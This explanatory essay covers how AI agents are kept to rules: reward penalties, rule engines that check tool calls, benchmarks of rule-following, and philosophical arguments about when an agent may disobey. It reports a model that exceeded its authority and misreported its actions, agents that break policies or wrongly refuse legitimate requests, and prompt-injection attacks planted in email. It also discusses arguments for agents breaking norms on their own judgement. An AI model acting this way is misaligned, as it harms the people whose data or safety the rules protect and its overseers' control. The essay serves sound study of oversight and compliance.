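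One answer is to penalize violations so heavily that the agent never gains from them. In 2025, the TU Wien group published a method that calculates the smallest penalties needed to enforce a strict ranking of norms, with the agent's task ranked last. It finds every policy that would be best under some combination of penalties, then selects the penalties that produce the desired ranking. Neufeld and colleagues report that this computation needed up to 256 gigabytes of memory for two norms in a small environment and would be infeasible for their Pac-Man maze.

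They also came to doubt that designers want a strict ranking. Suppose a self-driving car's highest norm is to avoid collisions. Leaving the garage always carries some risk of a collision, while staying inside carries none, so under a strict ranking the car never leaves. It ignores its passenger and every lower norm for a tiny reduction in risk. A probabilistic shield with a relative threshold has the same problem when one available action is perfectly safe.

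Their alternative is to train agents with many different combinations of penalties and choose the one that behaves best. To compare the agents, they use the formula

ζ = (average score / maximum score) + Σ b^w(i) × fᵢ.

Here fᵢ is 1 if the agent never breaks norm i and falls towards 0 as violations increase. The norm's rank is w(i), with higher numbers for more important norms, and b sets how far apart the ranks are. Two norms can share a rank. The designers use ζ to judge the result, but the agent receives only the penalties and never uses the formula.

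Suppose the hungry norm has rank 2, the vegetarian norm has rank 1, and two agents earn the same score. Agent A misses the deadline in 4% of games and eats an average of 0.6 orange ghosts per game out of a possible 2. Agent B misses it in 5% of games but eats only 0.2. With b at 10, A's norms contribute 100 × 0.96 + 10 × 0.7 = 103, and B's contribute 100 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.9 = 104. B wins because it does much better on the less important norm and only slightly worse on the more important one. With b at 100, the totals are 9,670 for A and 9,590 for B, so A wins. Raising b brings the formula closer to a strict ranking.

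The researchers set b to 10 and tried 100 combinations of penalties for each set of norms, with each penalty between 50 and 5,000. They trained five agents for each combination. Training one agent for 20 million steps took about five hours on a single processor core, so training every agent for that long would take around 2,500 hours of processor time for each set of norms.

For the vegan norm alone, the search selected a penalty of 1,637, about eight times what a ghost is worth. As the penalty rose, both violations and scores fell and then levelled off. Beyond that point the penalty works much like a prohibition, because eating a ghost is never worth it. But a designer can't make every penalty very large, because when the hungry and vegan norms applied together, too high a penalty for eating ghosts made the agents miss more deadlines.

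The experiments only partly support the case against strict rankings. For the hungry vegetarian, Neufeld and colleagues calculated which of the tested penalties would have come out best at other values of b. Moving towards a strict ranking led the agents to miss slightly fewer deadlines but eat many more orange ghosts, so they broke the lower norm far more often for a small gain. But their scores rose, because ghosts are worth points, so they didn't neglect everything else as the car in the garage does.

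A search can find penalties that make the agent behave as its designers want in one particular environment, but the agent still weighs those penalties against its rewards. Norm-guided learning can avoid this trade-off by always putting the norms first, but that is again a strict priority, which would keep the car in its garage. Norms taught through penalties also take more work to maintain. If the rewards change or somebody adds a norm, the designers may have to repeat the search and retrain the agent, while a normative supervisor can apply the new norm at the agent's next move.

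## How are language-model agents kept to rules today?

Pac-Man can move in only a few directions, so a program can check every move against the norms before the agent chooses one. An agent built on a language model, a program that generates text, has no such short list of actions. It receives descriptions of tools, each with a name and arguments to fill in. To act, the model writes a tool call, such as create_public_link(file = "Q3 report"). The surrounding software runs the call and returns the result as text, and the model then writes its next step.

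An agent with ten tools can make an unlimited number of different calls, because many arguments accept any text. An email tool takes any address and any message, and a tool that runs code can do almost anything the computer can. Nobody can list all these actions or model their effects, so engineers can't compute a shield for them as they did for the water tank.

A company can now state its rules in ordinary language, such as "Do not put customer data on public links", without translating them into temporal logic. The model may apply a rule to cases that no programmer listed, but it may also misread the rule or lose track of it halfway through a long task.

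### One tool call under four arrangements

Suppose the office agent's portal and mail gateway have both failed, and the model is about to write the call that creates a public link. The company could have handled this call in four ways.

The software that runs an agent can enforce a rule by leaving a tool out. The model then gets no description of the tool, and the software has nothing to run if the model writes the call anyway. This filter acts before the agent chooses, like the masks in reinforcement learning. But it blocks every use of the tool, so leaving out a tool that creates public links removes them for brochures as well as for customer data. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested a defence that picks the tools a task needs and removes the rest. In the tests, the defence blocked some tools the agent needed, and the tools it left in place could still be misused because it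 ignored their arguments.

The company could instead give the model the tool and put the rule in its written instructions. This comes closest to labelling, but NoA labels each plan with the norm it would break, whereas here the model has to infer that the rule applies to this file. Nothing blocks the call if the model fails to infer this or makes the call anyway.

A third possibility is a rule engine, a separate program that checks each call before it runs. The engine blocks the link and returns a message saying that the file contains customer data. This refusal is both a filter, because it blocks the call, and a label, because it attaches a reason to the call after the agent has chosen it. The agent can now tell its manager which rule blocked the link, and it has a reason to avoid similar calls that the engine doesn't cover.

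Finally, the model's developer could train it not to write such calls. The calls remain available and carry no information about the rule, so training is neither a filter nor a label. It works like the loyalty of Bench-Capon's machine gunners, who stay at their guns because they want to. However, *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) points out that retraining a leading model for a particular business is often impossible or impractical, because these models are large and their developers keep the weights private.

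### Rule engines that check each call

Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco now offer software that checks agents' actions outside the model, according to Joshi, Finin and colleagues (*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, 2026). The checks run outside the model because a model may respond differently each time it faces the same situation, while a rule engine always gives the same answer.

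Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing the rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check and what to do if they hold. One of their examples is

trigger Transfer, check !is_to_family_member, enforce user_inspection,

where the exclamation mark means "not". When the agent is about to transfer money to someone outside the family, the engine pauses and asks the user. A rule can also stop the agent or carry out a fixed action. Or it can tell the model that its plan breaks the rule and let it plan a correction, which uses the rule as a label. A designer can therefore choose between filtering and labelling separately for each rule.

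Wang and colleagues gave a household robot dangerous instructions in ten categories, such as pouring a mug of water over a laptop. Without rules to block unsafe actions, the robot carried out up to 79% of the instructions in a category. With the rules, it carried out none, and its success rate on safe tasks fell slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. The rule for pouring stops the robot unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet. The list includes houseplants but not laptops. The rule would also stop the robot from filling a bucket if nobody had added buckets to the list.

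A second test gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions, and the agent tried to run code in response to 422 of them. In two categories, the code did not contain the flaw the instructions asked for. In the others, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs, judged about one in six harmless, and let those run.

Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the results show that their language can express such rules. A company that has to guess the risks in advance would probably catch fewer. When the researchers had OpenAI's o1 model write the robot's rules from a few examples, 96% of the actions the rules flagged were dangerous, but the rules missed 29% of the dangerous actions.

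Progent addresses the problem that the tool calls an agent should be allowed to make depend on its current task. For example, an agent needs to send email when the user asks it to update a colleague, but sending email is suspicious when the user only wants a summary of the inbox. Each rule allows or forbids calls to a tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. Progent checks the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. A company can also add fixed rules that apply to every task, and the rules for a particular task can't allow anything the fixed rules forbid.

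A language model writes the rules for each task from the user's request, then proposes changes as the agent learns more. Since that model can make mistakes too, a solver compares the old rules P with the proposed rules P′. Let A(P) be the set of calls that P allows. The change takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the new rules allow nothing that the old ones did not. Any other change needs approval, either from a person or from a setting that the user has chosen beforehand.

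Suppose a user asks the agent to work through a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first, the agent is allowed only to search for that email. One task on the list is to post a summary of recent messages to Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent needs permission to read emails and post to Slack, which somebody has to approve. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the rules narrow to let it post only to that person, and this change needs no approval. If one of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the agent would need a new permission to obey it.

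Shi and colleagues measured how often agents carried out planted instructions in AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o did so 39.9% of the time with no defence and 1.0% of the time with Progent, which left its performance on its real tasks about the same. In the Progent test, every request for wider permissions was approved automatically. When people reviewed the rules and each request, the rate fell to zero. Only 6% of changes to the rules needed approval.

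These figures measure protection against outsiders, but an agent's employer may also have rules that a task-based engine lacks. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantee depends heavily on handwritten rules, and that people make mistakes when writing them. Shields are also vulnerable to mistakes in handwritten rules.

The wording of the refusal also matters. By default, Progent returns the reason for the refusal and an instruction to try other tools or arguments and finish the task. This is useful when a planted instruction has distracted the agent. But the office agent's only remaining ways to finish the task break the rule, so a suggestion to ask the manager would be better.

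### Obligations that come with permission

AgentSpec and Progent mainly determine whether a call can go ahead. AgenticRei, a prototype by Joshi and colleagues, also tracks what the agent must do afterwards. It reduces each call to the agent, the action and the thing acted on, for example (office agent, create public link, Q3 report). A logic engine then looks for matching rules and either permits the call, prohibits it or denies it because no rule applies. If the call is blocked, the agent receives a message about the violation instead of a result.

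The rules come in four kinds:

| Kind of rule | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who may do what, and under which conditions | Any agent may read a public document |
| Prohibition | Who must not do what, and under which conditions | No agent may delete a user's record |
| Obligation | What an agent must do, and for whom, once it uses a permission | An agent that installs software must notify the head of information security |
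| Dispensation | When an agent no longer has to fulfil an obligation | An agent need not report a payment if the customer is exempt |

One example in the paper combines a prohibition, a permission, an obligation and a dispensation. A payments agent must not make a high-value payment by itself. A permission overrides this prohibition if the agent presents an approval from the company's treasury. The permission comes with an obligation to file a report with the US authority for financial crime within 15 days. A dispensation cancels that obligation if the customer is exempt under banking law.

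The permission is a strong one, and it takes precedence because a separate rule ranks it above the prohibition, much as the superiority relation does in defeasible deontic logic. These examples have no weak permissions because the engine denies anything that no rule permits, so the office agent could not use the chat program that nobody had considered.

Rules can also apply to whole classes of things. Joshi and colleagues write a single prohibition on reading protected health information, and the engine applies it to every type of record in that class. If a hospital later adds genetic test results to the class, the prohibition covers them without any change to the rule, though somebody still has to classify each record correctly.

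Like the governors in electronic institutions, AgenticRei can block prohibited actions but cannot force an agent to meet its obligations. It adds each obligation to the result of the permitted action, starts a clock, and raises an alert if the agent misses the deadline.

All the obligations in the paper's examples follow from actions the engine has permitted, so none is a contrary-to-duty obligation. If a colleague mistakenly put customer data on a public link, an obligation that follows from a permitted action would not require the office agent to take the link down, because the agent would not have used a permission.

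In early measurements, the prototype took under 10 milliseconds per decision, so checking every call would hardly slow an agent down. It doesn't yet verify the signatures on approvals. Joshi and colleagues support the design with worked examples rather than trials, and those examples can't show how reliably a language model would fulfil an obligation that appears at the end of a tool's output.

### How well models follow written rules on their own

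Much of the evidence on written rules comes from simulated customer service. In tau2-bench, the agent talks to a simulated customer and reads and changes a database. A document sets out which changes the agent may make and what it must do first. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) notes that the correct response in many of the tasks is to refuse the customer's request.

Kang and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 four times on each task, first with only the written rules and then with various kinds of help. ToolGuard checks calls with fixed code. PolicyGuard has a second model check each call that would change the database and, if it blocks the call, tell the agent what is missing. Their own system, PolicyGuide, has a second model follow the whole conversation and tell the agent which step comes next. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

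| Help with the rules | Airline: should refuse | Airline: should act | Telecom: should refuse | Telecom: should act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 43% | 72% | 18% |
| ToolGuard | 97% | 21% | – | – |
| PolicyGuard | 100% | 44% | 73% | 21% |
| PolicyGuide | 98% | 59% | 90% | 85% |

With only the written rules, the model refused most of the airline requests it should have, but it got only 75% of these tasks right all four times. That consistency would matter more than the average to a company that receives the same improper request every day.

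The model did worse when it was supposed to make a change. Some of those failures may be unrelated to rules, because an agent can also fail by changing the wrong booking or refusing a legitimate request.

ToolGuard prevented most of the remaining improper changes but halved the model's success on proper ones. PolicyGuard prevented all of the improper ones without such a drop. The experiment doesn't isolate the value of the guidance that PolicyGuard gives with each refusal, because the two systems also check calls differently. ToolGuard uses fixed code, while PolicyGuard uses a second language model, which may make fewer wrong refusals.

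Checking individual calls barely helped in the telecom tasks, where more than half the rules concern the order of steps, compared with under 5% for the airline. For example, an agent has to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to do, and then verify that it worked. Most of this happens in conversation, before the agent makes any call that PolicyGuard would check. PolicyGuide turns the rules into a diagram of steps in advance and records how far each request has got. Its creators say it steers the agent but don't claim that it strictly enforces the rules, so it is closer to a label than to a filter.

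Putting the diagram in the agent's own instructions worked less well than having a second model keep track. When Kang and colleagues added the diagram without using the second model, the number of retail tasks the agent completed in all four attempts fell from 23 to 14 out of 40. With the second model, the agent completed 29.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested sixteen systems, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 555 business tasks such as processing orders and handling support requests. In 165 of the tasks, the agent also had to avoid a specific action, such as calling a forbidden tool or changing another customer's record. The systems avoided the forbidden action in 91.2% of attempts, but did so while completing the task correctly in only 66.8%. On tasks without such prohibitions, they succeeded in 82.1% of attempts.

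Most of the failed attempts on the restricted tasks (644 of 876) broke no prohibition and went wrong in some other way. The remaining 232 broke a prohibition, which is about one in eleven of all attempts. That would be a high rate for an agent that handles customer data all day.

Even the 91.2% figure may overstate how well the models follow rules. Banerjee and colleagues point out that an agent may avoid a forbidden action because it recognised the rule, because it failed to do anything, or because the software never showed it the tool at that point. Only the first is evidence that the model follows rules. The benchmark is strict in another respect, since it counts an attempt to call a forbidden tool as a violation even if the tool rejects the call.

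Agents also have more trouble when a task has more rules. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) tested three web agents on 375 tasks with a total of 3,057 rules, such as asking for consent before deleting a record. The agents completed 24.3% of the tasks, but only 15.0% without breaking a rule, a measure the paper calls *completion under policy*. They therefore broke at least one rule in more than a third of the tasks they completed. Completion under policy was 18.2% for tasks with one rule and 7.1% for tasks with five or more.

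These agents are far weaker than current ones, so the percentages are out of date. The decline as rules are added is less likely to be out of date, because small error rates add up. An agent that follows each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would follow every rule in 77% of tasks with five rules but only 36% of tasks with twenty. Tasks with many rules may also be harder in other ways, which would explain part of the drop that Levy and colleagues found.

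How a benchmark scores compliance affects the results too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that the original tau-bench compares the final state of the database with the correct one. This comparison catches a refund the agent should not have given, but it can miss an agent that cancels the right flight without first asking the customer to confirm, because the database ends up the same. *PROBE* (2026) therefore treats compliance as separate from completing the task and from avoiding harmful content, and searches for violations in tasks that otherwise went well.

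### Rules trained into the model

Every model in these tests had already learned some rules in training. Wang and colleagues' programming agent refused all 30 instructions to delete sensitive files, even without a rule engine. But it tried to run code for all 30 instructions in a category about predictable cryptography, where the harm is less obvious. Training seems to have taught the model to avoid some dangers reliably and others hardly at all.

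Training can also make a model less likely to follow planted instructions. In Shi and colleagues' tests, Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained for this purpose, carried them out 4.8% of the time without any other defence, far less often than GPT-4o. Adding the Progent filter reduced this to 0.3% by blocking many of the calls that the training failed to prevent.

Developers publish documents that describe the behaviour they want from their models. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models sets a few hard constraints that apply whatever the instructions or arguments, such as never helping anyone build weapons that could cause mass casualties, and leaves most other decisions to the model's judgement. OpenAI's Model Spec also has some absolute limits, but it relies more on ranking instructions by their source to settle conflicts. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of the company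 that builds an application, then the user's. Levy and colleagues use a similar order in their benchmark, where an agent has to keep a software project private if the organisation requires it, even when the user asks to make it public.

Even an absolute prohibition in a document like these is a norm in the sense used here, because the model can still break it. One advantage of a prohibition is that a model can always comply by refusing, just as van Riemsdijk and colleagues' agents could always comply by waiting. Judgement matters more when refusing is itself a failure, as it often is for an agent that has been given a task.

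OpenAI ran into this difficulty with GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September 2026, it shelved the model's planned October release because the model had not met its safety standards in internal tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to exceed its authority without checking back and did not always accurately disclose what it had done.

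The same model had become better at finishing tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. The office agent faces this problem at half past four. A model that gives up when the portal fails is not much use, but one that has learned to keep trying is more likely to use the public link, unless it has also learned when to stop and ask.

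## Should an agent ever be able to break a rule?

An agent that can never break a rule will sometimes do harm by complying, but one that can will sometimes do so without a good reason. Slavkovik and colleagues consider the harm from compliance serious enough that intelligent agents should be capable of disobedience, by which they mean breaking a norm on purpose. This excludes cases where an agent breaks a rule it didn't know about, for which the remedy is to make the rules clearer.

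### Why an agent might need to disobey

They argue in part that constraints rarely fit every situation. Circumstances change after someone writes a rule, so a rule that once worked well may later require the wrong action. People also value different things, and agents that interact can produce results that nobody planned.

Breaking even a good rule can be justified. Slavkovik and colleagues take a test from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who asks whether impartial and reasonable people would publicly allow the violation. A violation is strongly justifiable if all of them would allow it, weakly justifiable if only some would, and unjustifiable if none would. Slavkovik and colleagues also discuss researchers who go further and argue that an agent has a duty to break a norm when following it would damage the value the norm is meant to protect.

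Violations can also show that a rule is bad. If many agents break the same rule and give the same reason, the people in charge of the rule have reason to review it. A filter that removes the action before the agent chooses produces no such evidence, but one that blocks the action after the agent chooses it can at least log the attempt.

### Four types of disobedience

Suppose a driverless taxi exceeds a limit of 50 km/h on a dry, empty road to reach its destination sooner. Slavkovik and colleagues call this direct disobedience, because the taxi breaks the rule for a gain and has no justification. The same speeding is a justified exception if the passenger is having a medical emergency. A robot guide dog also makes a justified exception if its user tells it to cross at a green light and it moves the other way because it detects a car running the red light.

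Their example of civil disobedience involves a social media platform that bans explicit content, including images of female nipples, and uses an automated moderator. Activists openly post images of breastfeeding and videos about breast self-examination, and accept being banned, because they want the platform to change its rule.

The last type is trolling, as when a driverless car always exceeds the speed limit, whatever it is, because its owner wants everyone to know he can afford to ignore the law.

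| Type | Is the violation hidden? | Reason offered | How the institution should respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | Yes | No justification | Impose the sanction and check whether monitoring is good enough |
| Justified exception | It makes no difference | Why the sanction should not apply | Record the violation and waive or reduce the sanction |
| Civil disobedience | No, publicity is the aim | Why the rule should change | Impose the sanction and pass the protest to those who review the rules |
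| Trolling | No, publicity is the aim | None | Impose the sanction, ignore the violation when reviewing the rule, and check whether the sanction works |

In the last two examples, the motives belong to people. The activists break the platform's rule, and the automated moderator enforces it. The car speeds because of what its owner wants. The examples therefore make a better case for machines that can make exceptions than for machines that can protest.

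A camera records the same speed whether or not the taxi's passenger is ill, so the institution needs to know why the taxi was speeding. Slavkovik and colleagues propose that the institution first work out which norms applied and which the agent broke, then check the agent's reason against the evidence. If the reason is acceptable, the institution waives the fine but keeps the violation on record. The speed limit doesn't change, and anyone who reviews the limit can count how often the institution has waived the fine. A violation that fits no other category counts as direct disobedience, so an agent gains nothing from a reason that fails the check.

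### How an agent could decide to disobey

An agent can often predict how the institution will classify each of its options. Slavkovik and colleagues adapt a method from moral philosophy to show how it could use this information. Each reason gets two weights. The justifying weight, JW, measures how strongly the reason supports option A over option B, and the requiring weight, RW, measures how strongly it counts against choosing B instead. Then

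A is acceptable against B if JW(A over B) ≥ RW(B over A), and
A is required against B if RW(A over B) > JW(B over A).

Suppose an activist is deciding whether to post openly or obey the ban. The reasons for posting are public health, the chance of reform and the value of acting openly. Their justifying weights total 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, and their requiring weights total 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. The reasons for obeying are to avoid being banned and to keep up general respect for the rules. Their justifying weights total 2 + 2 = 4, and their requiring weights total 2 + 1 = 3. Posting is acceptable because its justifying weight (8) is at least as great as the requiring weight for obeying (3). It is also required because its requiring weight (5) is greater than the justifying weight for obeying (4).

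The second result depends on one point of weight. If avoiding a ban had a justifying weight of 3 instead of 2, the comparison would be 5 against 5, and posting would still be acceptable, but so would obeying. Slavkovik and colleagues chose the weights to illustrate the method, and a real agent's weights could easily be off by one point.

Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. They considered testing a small system in a narrow domain, but decided it would teach them no more about the weaknesses of their proposal than further analysis would. That is reasonable for a classification, but it leaves open whether an agent can recognise a justified exception when it meets one. The case against disobedience depends largely on whether agents can do this.

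### When the agent misjudges the exception

Justified exceptions are usually rare, so even an accurate agent may break rules mostly by mistake. Suppose a fleet of taxis makes 1,000 trips with passengers who seem distressed, and 10 of these are real emergencies. The taxis' software detects 9 of the 10 but also mistakes 5% of the other 990 trips, or about 50, for emergencies. It classifies about 95% of the trips correctly, but if the taxis break a rule whenever it detects an emergency, more than four in five violations are unjustified.

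That could still be acceptable if the 9 justified violations did more good than the 50 unjustified ones did harm, which would require the average benefit to be more than about five and a half times the average harm. Getting a dying passenger to hospital on empty roads might meet that condition. An office agent publishing customer data seems less likely to meet it, because nobody can reliably take the data back.

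An agent that suspects an exception can also report the conflict and ask a person instead of deciding alone. If the office agent is wrong about an exception but asks its manager before using the public link, the manager loses a minute and the agent leaks no data. The taxi could call an emergency operator while driving at the legal speed. But somebody would have to answer 59 calls to find 9 emergencies, and a person who gets mostly false alarms may start to approve or refuse requests without reading them.

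The guide dog has no time to ask, but it disobeys mainly by refusing to go forward. If it has misjudged the approaching car, its user loses a few seconds at the kerb, whereas a taxi that speeds by mistake puts other people in danger. A designer can therefore give an agent more freedom to refuse an order than to do something prohibited. This works less well when refusing is also dangerous. For example, a care robot that wrongly refuses to fetch an inhaler could kill its patient.

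### Breaking a rule no more than necessary

An agent that is right to break a rule may still break it more than necessary. Jones and Wray (2024), in *Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning*, studied this with a simulated robot that patrols the edge of a warehouse. The robot must visit a set share of the edge squares within a limited number of moves, and it should avoid entering squares occupied by people. Jones and Wray implemented the norm against entering occupied squares either as a filter, which removes those squares from the planner's options, or as a penalty that the planner adds to a route for each occupied square on it.

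In an easy layout, a short detour avoids everyone. The robot with the filter and a robot with a penalty of 9 both took it. A robot with a penalty of 2 went straight through people's squares, although it had enough moves to go round them.

In a harder layout, the route around people takes 30 moves. When the robot was allowed at most 29, the filter left it with no acceptable route, so it stayed at its starting point and disturbed nobody. The robots with costs completed the patrol by going through an occupied square.

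Jones and Wray then corrected both designs. If the filtered robot finds no route, it now plans again with permission to disturb one person, which let it complete the patrol in the hard layout. The robot with the low penalty for disturbing people now checks whether it has moves to spare and, if so, plans again with a higher penalty. With this change, it avoided everyone in the easy layout.

Relaxing the filter also took less computation than setting a high cost from the start. In the hard layout, the planner needed 3,913 decision steps with the relaxed filter and 14,654 with a cost of 9. With the filter, the robot considers routes through people only after finding that no other route exists.

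This shows that an agent can treat a rule as absolute at first and still break it when it has to. The experiment doesn't show that an agent can judge when a task justifies breaking a rule, because Jones and Wray assumed the patrol mattered more than the norm and built that into the robot. They also suggest that an agent could treat a norm as a strict prohibition whenever it doesn't know how much harm a violation would do. With a rule about customer data, such an agent would often behave the same way as one with a filter.

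### Sanctions that don't deter

A sanction such as a fine deters people who dislike losing money. A driverless taxi has no money and no such dislike, so an institution can fine it after every violation without making the next one less likely, unless somebody has built the fines into the taxi's program or training.

Slavkovik and colleagues point out that a sanction doesn't have to fall on the agent itself. When their household robot goes to its charging station instead of bringing its owner a third beer, the sanction is a complaint to the manufacturer and a claim for reimbursement. The manufacturer can then change the program. This is a good reply when a company is responsible for the agent and can correct it. One correction might fix every copy of the program, but until then every copy will tend to make the same mistake.

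The reply fails for the owner who speeds to show off his wealth, since he is happy to pay. Slavkovik and colleagues conclude that the sanction has to change in such cases, but they also warn against making sanctions too harsh, since a punishment such as execution for walking on the grass would do more harm than the violation. Taking the speeding car off the road might be a better sanction, and it would also make further violations impossible.

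### People who invent an emergency

An agent that accepts reasons for exceptions gives people a motive to invent them. If taxis speed for passengers in medical emergencies, a passenger who is late for a flight can claim to have chest pains. Language-model agents already face a similar problem when an email contains a planted instruction, and an attacker could easily add a claim of urgency. A filter isn't vulnerable to invented reasons because it blocks forbidden actions regardless of the reason given.

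The institution can check the reason afterwards, but the minimum check that Slavkovik and colleagues describe is weak. The reason has to be relevant to the violation and consistent with the agent's account, and reliable evidence must not contradict it. A passenger's claim of chest pains would usually pass, since a taxi has no reliable evidence about the passenger's heart.

A designer could require evidence for the claim instead of only a lack of evidence against it. The taxi could be allowed to speed only on the way to a hospital, and only after an emergency operator had agreed. Somebody who just wanted to reach the airport would then gain nothing by lying. The office agent's request for an exception should go to the manager through a separate channel, because an attacker who writes a false emergency into an email may also write the manager's approval into it.

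### People who rely on the rule

Rules also help people who have no contact with the agent. A pedestrian decides whether to cross partly by assuming that cars will keep roughly to the speed limit. If a taxi speeds for a justified reason, the passenger benefits, but the pedestrian has less time to cross than expected. In the worked example of Slavkovik and colleagues, respect for the rules is one of the reasons to obey, so an agent can take this drawback into account. But the pedestrian can't observe that calculation, so it doesn't help them decide whether to cross.

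Ambulances use sirens and flashing lights to warn people when they break a traffic rule, but a taxi has neither. An agent that can't warn the people affected has a stronger reason to follow the rule. Asking for permission first protects only some of the people who rely on the rule. If a manager has to approve every exception, the manager knows that the office agent hasn't made any others, but the customers whose data goes over the link still get no warning.

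### Setting a reason aside

So far, the agent has either been unable to take the prohibited option or has weighed it against its goals. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described another way to treat a rule, arguing that people sometimes have a reason to leave certain other reasons out of their decisions. Moore, who debated the idea with Raz for decades, defines such an *exclusionary reason* in *Requiem for a Concept* (2023) as a reason not to act for certain reasons.

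In one of Raz's examples, Colin promises his wife that he will base decisions about their son's education only on the boy's interests. Suppose the best school is so expensive that Colin would have to give up a holiday. He can still see that a cheaper school would save the holiday, and he may care a great deal about the holiday, but because of his promise he should not choose the cheaper school for that reason.

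Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, explains that Raz analysed some obligations as *protected reasons*. A protected reason combines an ordinary reason to do something with an exclusionary reason that shields it from some of the reasons against. The obligation doesn't have to be important. In Heuer's example, a promise to meet a friend for lunch can give way when an elderly relative urgently needs help. Such a promise would normally exclude reasons like a better invitation for the same day.

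In its earlier calculation, the office agent chose the public link because on-time delivery was worth 10 and the expected sanction was only 5. If the rule also excludes convenience and punctuality as reasons for breaking it, the agent ignores the 10. The link is then worth −5, so the agent waits. Raising the value of punctuality to 1,000 would make the link worth 995 without the exclusion, but with it the link would still be worth −5.

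The second agent can still suggest the link to a manager, and it can respond to reasons the rule doesn't exclude. If the report listed patients who had received a contaminated drug, the danger to their lives could count in favour of sending it, or at least of waking the manager. A strict ranking of norms above goals would not distinguish these reasons from the excluded ones, because it depends on how important a goal is rather than what kind of reason it provides.

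Moore's comparison with threats shows how this differs from the way many norm-aware agents treat norms. On Raz's view, a threat gives someone a new reason to act but doesn't exclude any other reasons, so the person can still weigh the threatened harm against the benefits of refusing. An agent that follows a norm only to avoid a sanction treats the norm as a threat, which is why the merchant trained with penalties would take the wood once its price had risen far enough.

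Moore also distinguishes exercising authority from giving expert advice. A weather forecast gives people better grounds for believing that they would get wet at a picnic, but it doesn't change the reasons for or against having one. If a company's rule works like advice from its lawyers, an agent with information that the lawyers lacked may have grounds to doubt the rule in that case. But if the company is exercising its authority over its data, the agent can report better information to the company but isn't entitled to break the rule because of it.

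### Does exclusion do any work?

Setting real reasons aside will sometimes lead to a worse decision. In *The Authority of Law and Indirect Theories of Decision-Making*, Rocchè places Raz's account of authority among theories that recommend an imperfect way of deciding because it gives the best results in the long run. In the taxi fleet example, taxis that never speed on their own judgement would fail 9 passengers whom the other taxis would have helped, but would also avoid about 50 unjustified violations. Whether this is better overall depends on the stakes and on how well the software judges emergencies.

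*The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* (Himma, 2024) argues that good practical reasoning never needs exclusionary reasons. The office agent seems to support this view, because a large enough sanction would also make it wait. For any one decision, a designer could find weights that produce the same choice as an exclusion. But the designer may have to revise those weights, like any penalty, when the agent's goals change, which isn't necessary with an exclusion. Exclusions may therefore be useful in designing an agent even if Himma is right about ideal reasoning.

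It is hard to tell whether an agent has set a reason aside. A language model can write that it is ignoring the deadline and still be influenced by it. A company could test this by giving the agent tasks that differ only in how urgent the report is. If the agent uses the link more often when the deadline is closer, urgency still affects its choice.

Someone also has to specify which reasons the rule excludes. Describing kinds of reasons should take less work than describing every situation where they might arise, but an agent could misclassify a reason. For example, it might treat a late report as a danger to the customer's welfare when the customer would only be annoyed.

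### Options a person could not take

Alternatively, the agent may not treat the prohibited action as a real option. In *Moral incapacity* (1995), the philosopher Bernard Williams considers what people mean when they say, usually as praise, that someone could not act in a certain way. For example, people might say that a loyal friend could never betray a confidence. She is physically able to do it, but her character rules it out.

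Sometimes the action would never occur to the person. Williams says that this may be a virtue or a failing, such as a kind of feebleness. In cases that Williams considers more central, someone thinks about an action and concludes that he can't do it. This resembles an exclusionary reason in that the person can understand what he would gain by acting. But he has found out something about himself, rather than followed a rule about which reasons to use.

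A mask gives an agent only an external incapacity, which disappears when the mask is removed, as it did for Huang and Ontañón's game-playing agents. Training a language model not to propose a leak comes closer to the incapacity Williams describes, because the disposition stays with the model when the surrounding software changes. Such trained prohibitions still sometimes fail.

Philosophers also disagree about where such limits come from. *Knowledge of Moral Incapacity* (2023) argues that they come from a person's own reason rather than from something outside it, because this best explains how people know what they could not do. A similar distinction matters for machines, whether or not they can have a character, because a model that understands why a rule exists is more likely to apply it to new tools.

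An agent that never considers forbidden actions can also fail at its job. If the office agent has to check a shared folder for security problems, it needs to consider how somebody might publish the data. If it doesn't think of public links, it won't warn anyone that a colleague has created one.

### When the rule binds the people who use the software

Removing an option from a program is different from removing it from a person. Slavkovik and colleagues point out that people are easier to constrain in a digital environment than in the physical world, which tempts designers to replace norms with constraints when they move an activity online. They argue that doing so can violate people's basic rights and make society less safe.

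The activists on the social media platform need to be able to break the rule. If the platform's software blocked their images before anyone saw them, there would be no posts, and no bans for other users to object to. From the platform's records, it might seem that everybody accepted the rule. Slavkovik and colleagues also discuss Klang's argument that people should tolerate civil disobedience online for the same reasons as they do offline.

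Whistleblowing raises a similar problem, although Slavkovik and colleagues don't include it in their four types. A whistleblower discloses information from an organisation to reveal a danger to the public, and sometimes has to remain anonymous. Suppose an employee finds evidence that the company is hiding a dangerous fault in a product. Software that blocks documents from leaving the company protects customer data, but also stops the employee from sending the evidence to a regulator. A system that allows the transfer but records the sender's name lets the employee choose, though the employee may be too afraid of being identified to send it.

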